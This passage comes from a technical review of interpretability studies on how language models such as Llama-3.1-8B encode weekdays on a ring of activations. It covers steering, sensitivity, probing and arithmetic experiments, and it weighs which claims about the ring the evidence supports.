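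This is their strongest result, because the search did not use the activation curve. Still, a path that must produce "Friday" and then "Saturday" on its way from Thursday to Sunday will tend to pass near the averages for Friday and Saturday, where the model normally produces those answers. Running the search with the days scrambled in the target outputs would presumably recover a scrambled curve, and it would show how much of the 0.77 depends on calendar order.

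### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues moved the intervention to the start of the network. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," they changed the activation at the day's name after layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. To steer to a point on the curve, they added that point to the prompt's activation and subtracted the average activation for the prompt's day. As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

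When Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions, steering at the day's name in layer 2 again gave steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 gave a smooth response. The different sentences therefore don't explain the difference from the smooth result. The researchers argue that a late change passes almost directly into the output, whereas many layers of computation can sharpen an early one.

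Suppose the log-odds of Wednesday against Tuesday rise steadily from −4 to 4 along the arc between them. Wednesday's share of their combined probability then climbs from 10% to 90% over the middle 55% of the arc, which looks smooth. If later layers sharpen the output by multiplying the log-odds by five, the same climb takes only 11% of the arc and looks like a step, even though the steered activations are identical. Whether the output changes smoothly or in a step therefore doesn't show whether the points between days have a meaning.

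Gupta and colleagues also argue from sensitivity. Earlier work found that activations from real inputs often sit in regions where small changes have little effect downstream, so if the points between days are unnatural, the network should be more sensitive there. To test this, they measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect the activation seven-eighths of the way through the network. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

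| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days' averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The regions of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title. The large ratios along the ring are unsurprising, because a push from Tuesday towards Wednesday has most effect where the model is about to switch from one to the other. The ratios for random directions are more informative because those pushes favour no particular day. In those directions, the effect is small in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. To check whether the pattern came from the names of the days in the output, Gupta and colleagues ruled out those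 names as next tokens. The pattern weakened but did not disappear. They caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these low-sensitivity regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

### Looking for something between the days

A more direct approach is to consider what the points between Monday and Tuesday could mean and look for inputs that put activations there. Time of day is the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues saw phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the neighbouring day.

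Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "It was 7 pm on Monday." with 22 different hours. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3°, while the averages for neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle represented time continuously, one hour would correspond to about 2.1°, so the largest shift was equivalent to only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

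Gupta and colleagues then ran a steering test to check whether the model uses these small shifts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. They kept 12 of 32 sentence openings, dropping those for which the model already strongly favoured one hour. They based this choice only on the unsteered predictions, so it did not favour any steering result.

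If the ring measured time, moving the activation halfway to the next day should change the prediction by about 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours (roughly a minute). A random push of the same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. A push of that size along the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. This last result makes the negative one convincing because it shows that the test can detect a direction that does carry the time of day.

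The position between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied the balance between the days. As the balance became more even, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, along the spoke of one of the two days. For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. The result is less clear for neighbouring days, which are the days on either side of an arc. Their spokes are too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly.

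Wurgaft and colleagues made a larger Llama model less certain by asking about bigger numbers of days, and the averages formed rings stacked into a curved tube. In both studies, uncertainty changes something other than position around the ring.

The analysis of web text mentioned earlier began with 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. Gupta and colleagues used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. For each remaining excerpt, they made six more versions by substituting the other days, then subtracted the average activation of all seven. If the ring measured time, a phrase meaning "late in the day" should rotate activations around it, and the subtraction would not remove that rotation. If the remaining scatter of 0.23 radii were normal and equal in all directions, only about 0.6% of activations would lie past the midpoint to a neighbouring day.

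The clusters are less surprising given that every excerpt ends in one of seven tokens and Gupta and colleagues read the activation at that token, so each activation starts as one of seven fixed vectors. Expressions such as "midweek" or "the night before Tuesday" might fall between the days, but the sample could not include them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are already discrete and may be especially likely to look discrete in a model, and they suggest colour as a better test because it varies continuously. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the ring as a clock, but weaker evidence that points between days have no meaning.

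### Arithmetic without the ring

The ring could still be useful if the model moved around it in steps of whole days. To add three days to Wednesday, it would rotate the activation by three-sevenths of a turn. Small networks trained only on clock-like addition do something similar, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition instead.

They located the calculation with distributed alignment search, restricted to linear maps with at most 16 dimensions. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting day or month between two prompts at the last token changed the answer as predicted over 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the result of the addition began to work. The same layer was decisive for weekdays, months, hours and plain sums.

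Switching off 28 neurons in this MLP cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86%. The 15 neurons most involved with weekdays are all among these 28. Each neuron's activity repeats as the sum increases, with a period such as 2, 5 or 10. The model therefore does calculate with circles, but their periods match the decimal system rather than the seven-day week.

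The model's mistakes fit this account. Most occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". On a ring, the step from December to February is no harder than any other two-month step, but a model that first computes 14 must then convert that to February. Even among the month questions the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

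Some of their other evidence is weaker. They looked for the ring of answers in only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a ring in smaller components at layer 18. They also steered weekday answers with directions fitted only on plain sums, but needed ten times the usual strength, which may have pushed activations well outside their natural range. The evidence from the swaps, the neurons and the pattern of mistakes doesn't depend on the ring search or the steering.

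Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, by which point the model has already worked out its answer, so they were replacing one finished answer with another. Gupta and colleagues found a matching pattern when they steered at different layers. Steering at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onwards. Steering at the last token had no effect before layer 18, but by layer 31 it produced the intended answer 83% of the time.

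### Presence and use

Detecting a ring is weak evidence that a model uses it, because the ring would probably be there anyway. Suppose a ring appears in 95% of models that use it and 90% of models that don't. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a model uses it by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. These figures are invented, but the rate among models that don't use the ring should be high, since word counts alone can produce such rings, and GPT-2 has the weekday ring yet fails at weekday arithmetic.

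The best reply is that steering directly tests whether the model uses the ring. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's short account of the work by Wurgaft and colleagues, points out that the geometry of activations and the geometry of behaviour "need not align at all". Steering along the ring moved the output from day to day in order, when it could have produced unrelated outputs. The search in the opposite direction, from behaviour to activations, led back to nearly the same path. If the ring were a by-product that later layers ignored, moving along it would not change the output.

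This reply establishes that later layers respond to differences between the days. Engels and colleagues had shown the same in early layers, where setting an activation's position in a single plane was enough to change the answer. But a network that stored seven unrelated vectors for the seven days would respond to them too, because steering from one day's average to another's replaces the first day with the second. The answer should change to match the new day however the days are arranged.

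To show that the arrangement matters, a researcher has to change it while keeping the days distinct. For example, they could move the seven averages at layer 28 until all were equally far apart, shifting each prompt's activation along with its day. If the model still gave the right answers but no longer assigned more of the leftover probability to neighbouring days, this would show that the ring makes errors on nearby days more likely than errors on distant ones. If the leftover probability stayed where it was, the later layers would not need the ring even for that. The control would apply changes of the same size that preserve the distances between days.

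### Where the five claims stand

The evidence for the five meanings of "the model represents weekdays on a circle" is now very uneven.

1. **The points have this arrangement.** This is well established for the averages at the day's name, which Gupta and colleagues found in calendar order at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 2 to 28. In web text, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens.
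2. **The arrangement exceeds what the method gives without structure.** The order of the days does, and so does the closing of the week between Sunday and Monday. The smooth closed curve and the correlation of 0.99 do not, at least until someone compares them with scrambled orders.
3. **The network learned it.** Each day's name is a single token in the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, so spelling cannot explain the order, and a random network would have no reason to produce it. Training did, but what the network learned may be little more than which words occur together.
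4. **Points between the labelled ones also have meaning.** The evidence is mostly against this. Neither time of day nor uncertainty moves activations far around the ring, and steering between days leaves the predicted hour unchanged. Nobody has yet tested expressions that refer to something between two days.
5. **The network uses it.** The model uses the identity of the day, and Llama-3.1-8B adds days without rotating around the ring. Whether the circular arrangement does anything, for instance in spreading leftover probability over neighbouring days, is an open question. The model may also use the ring for questions about how far apart two days are, which Feucht and colleagues did not study.
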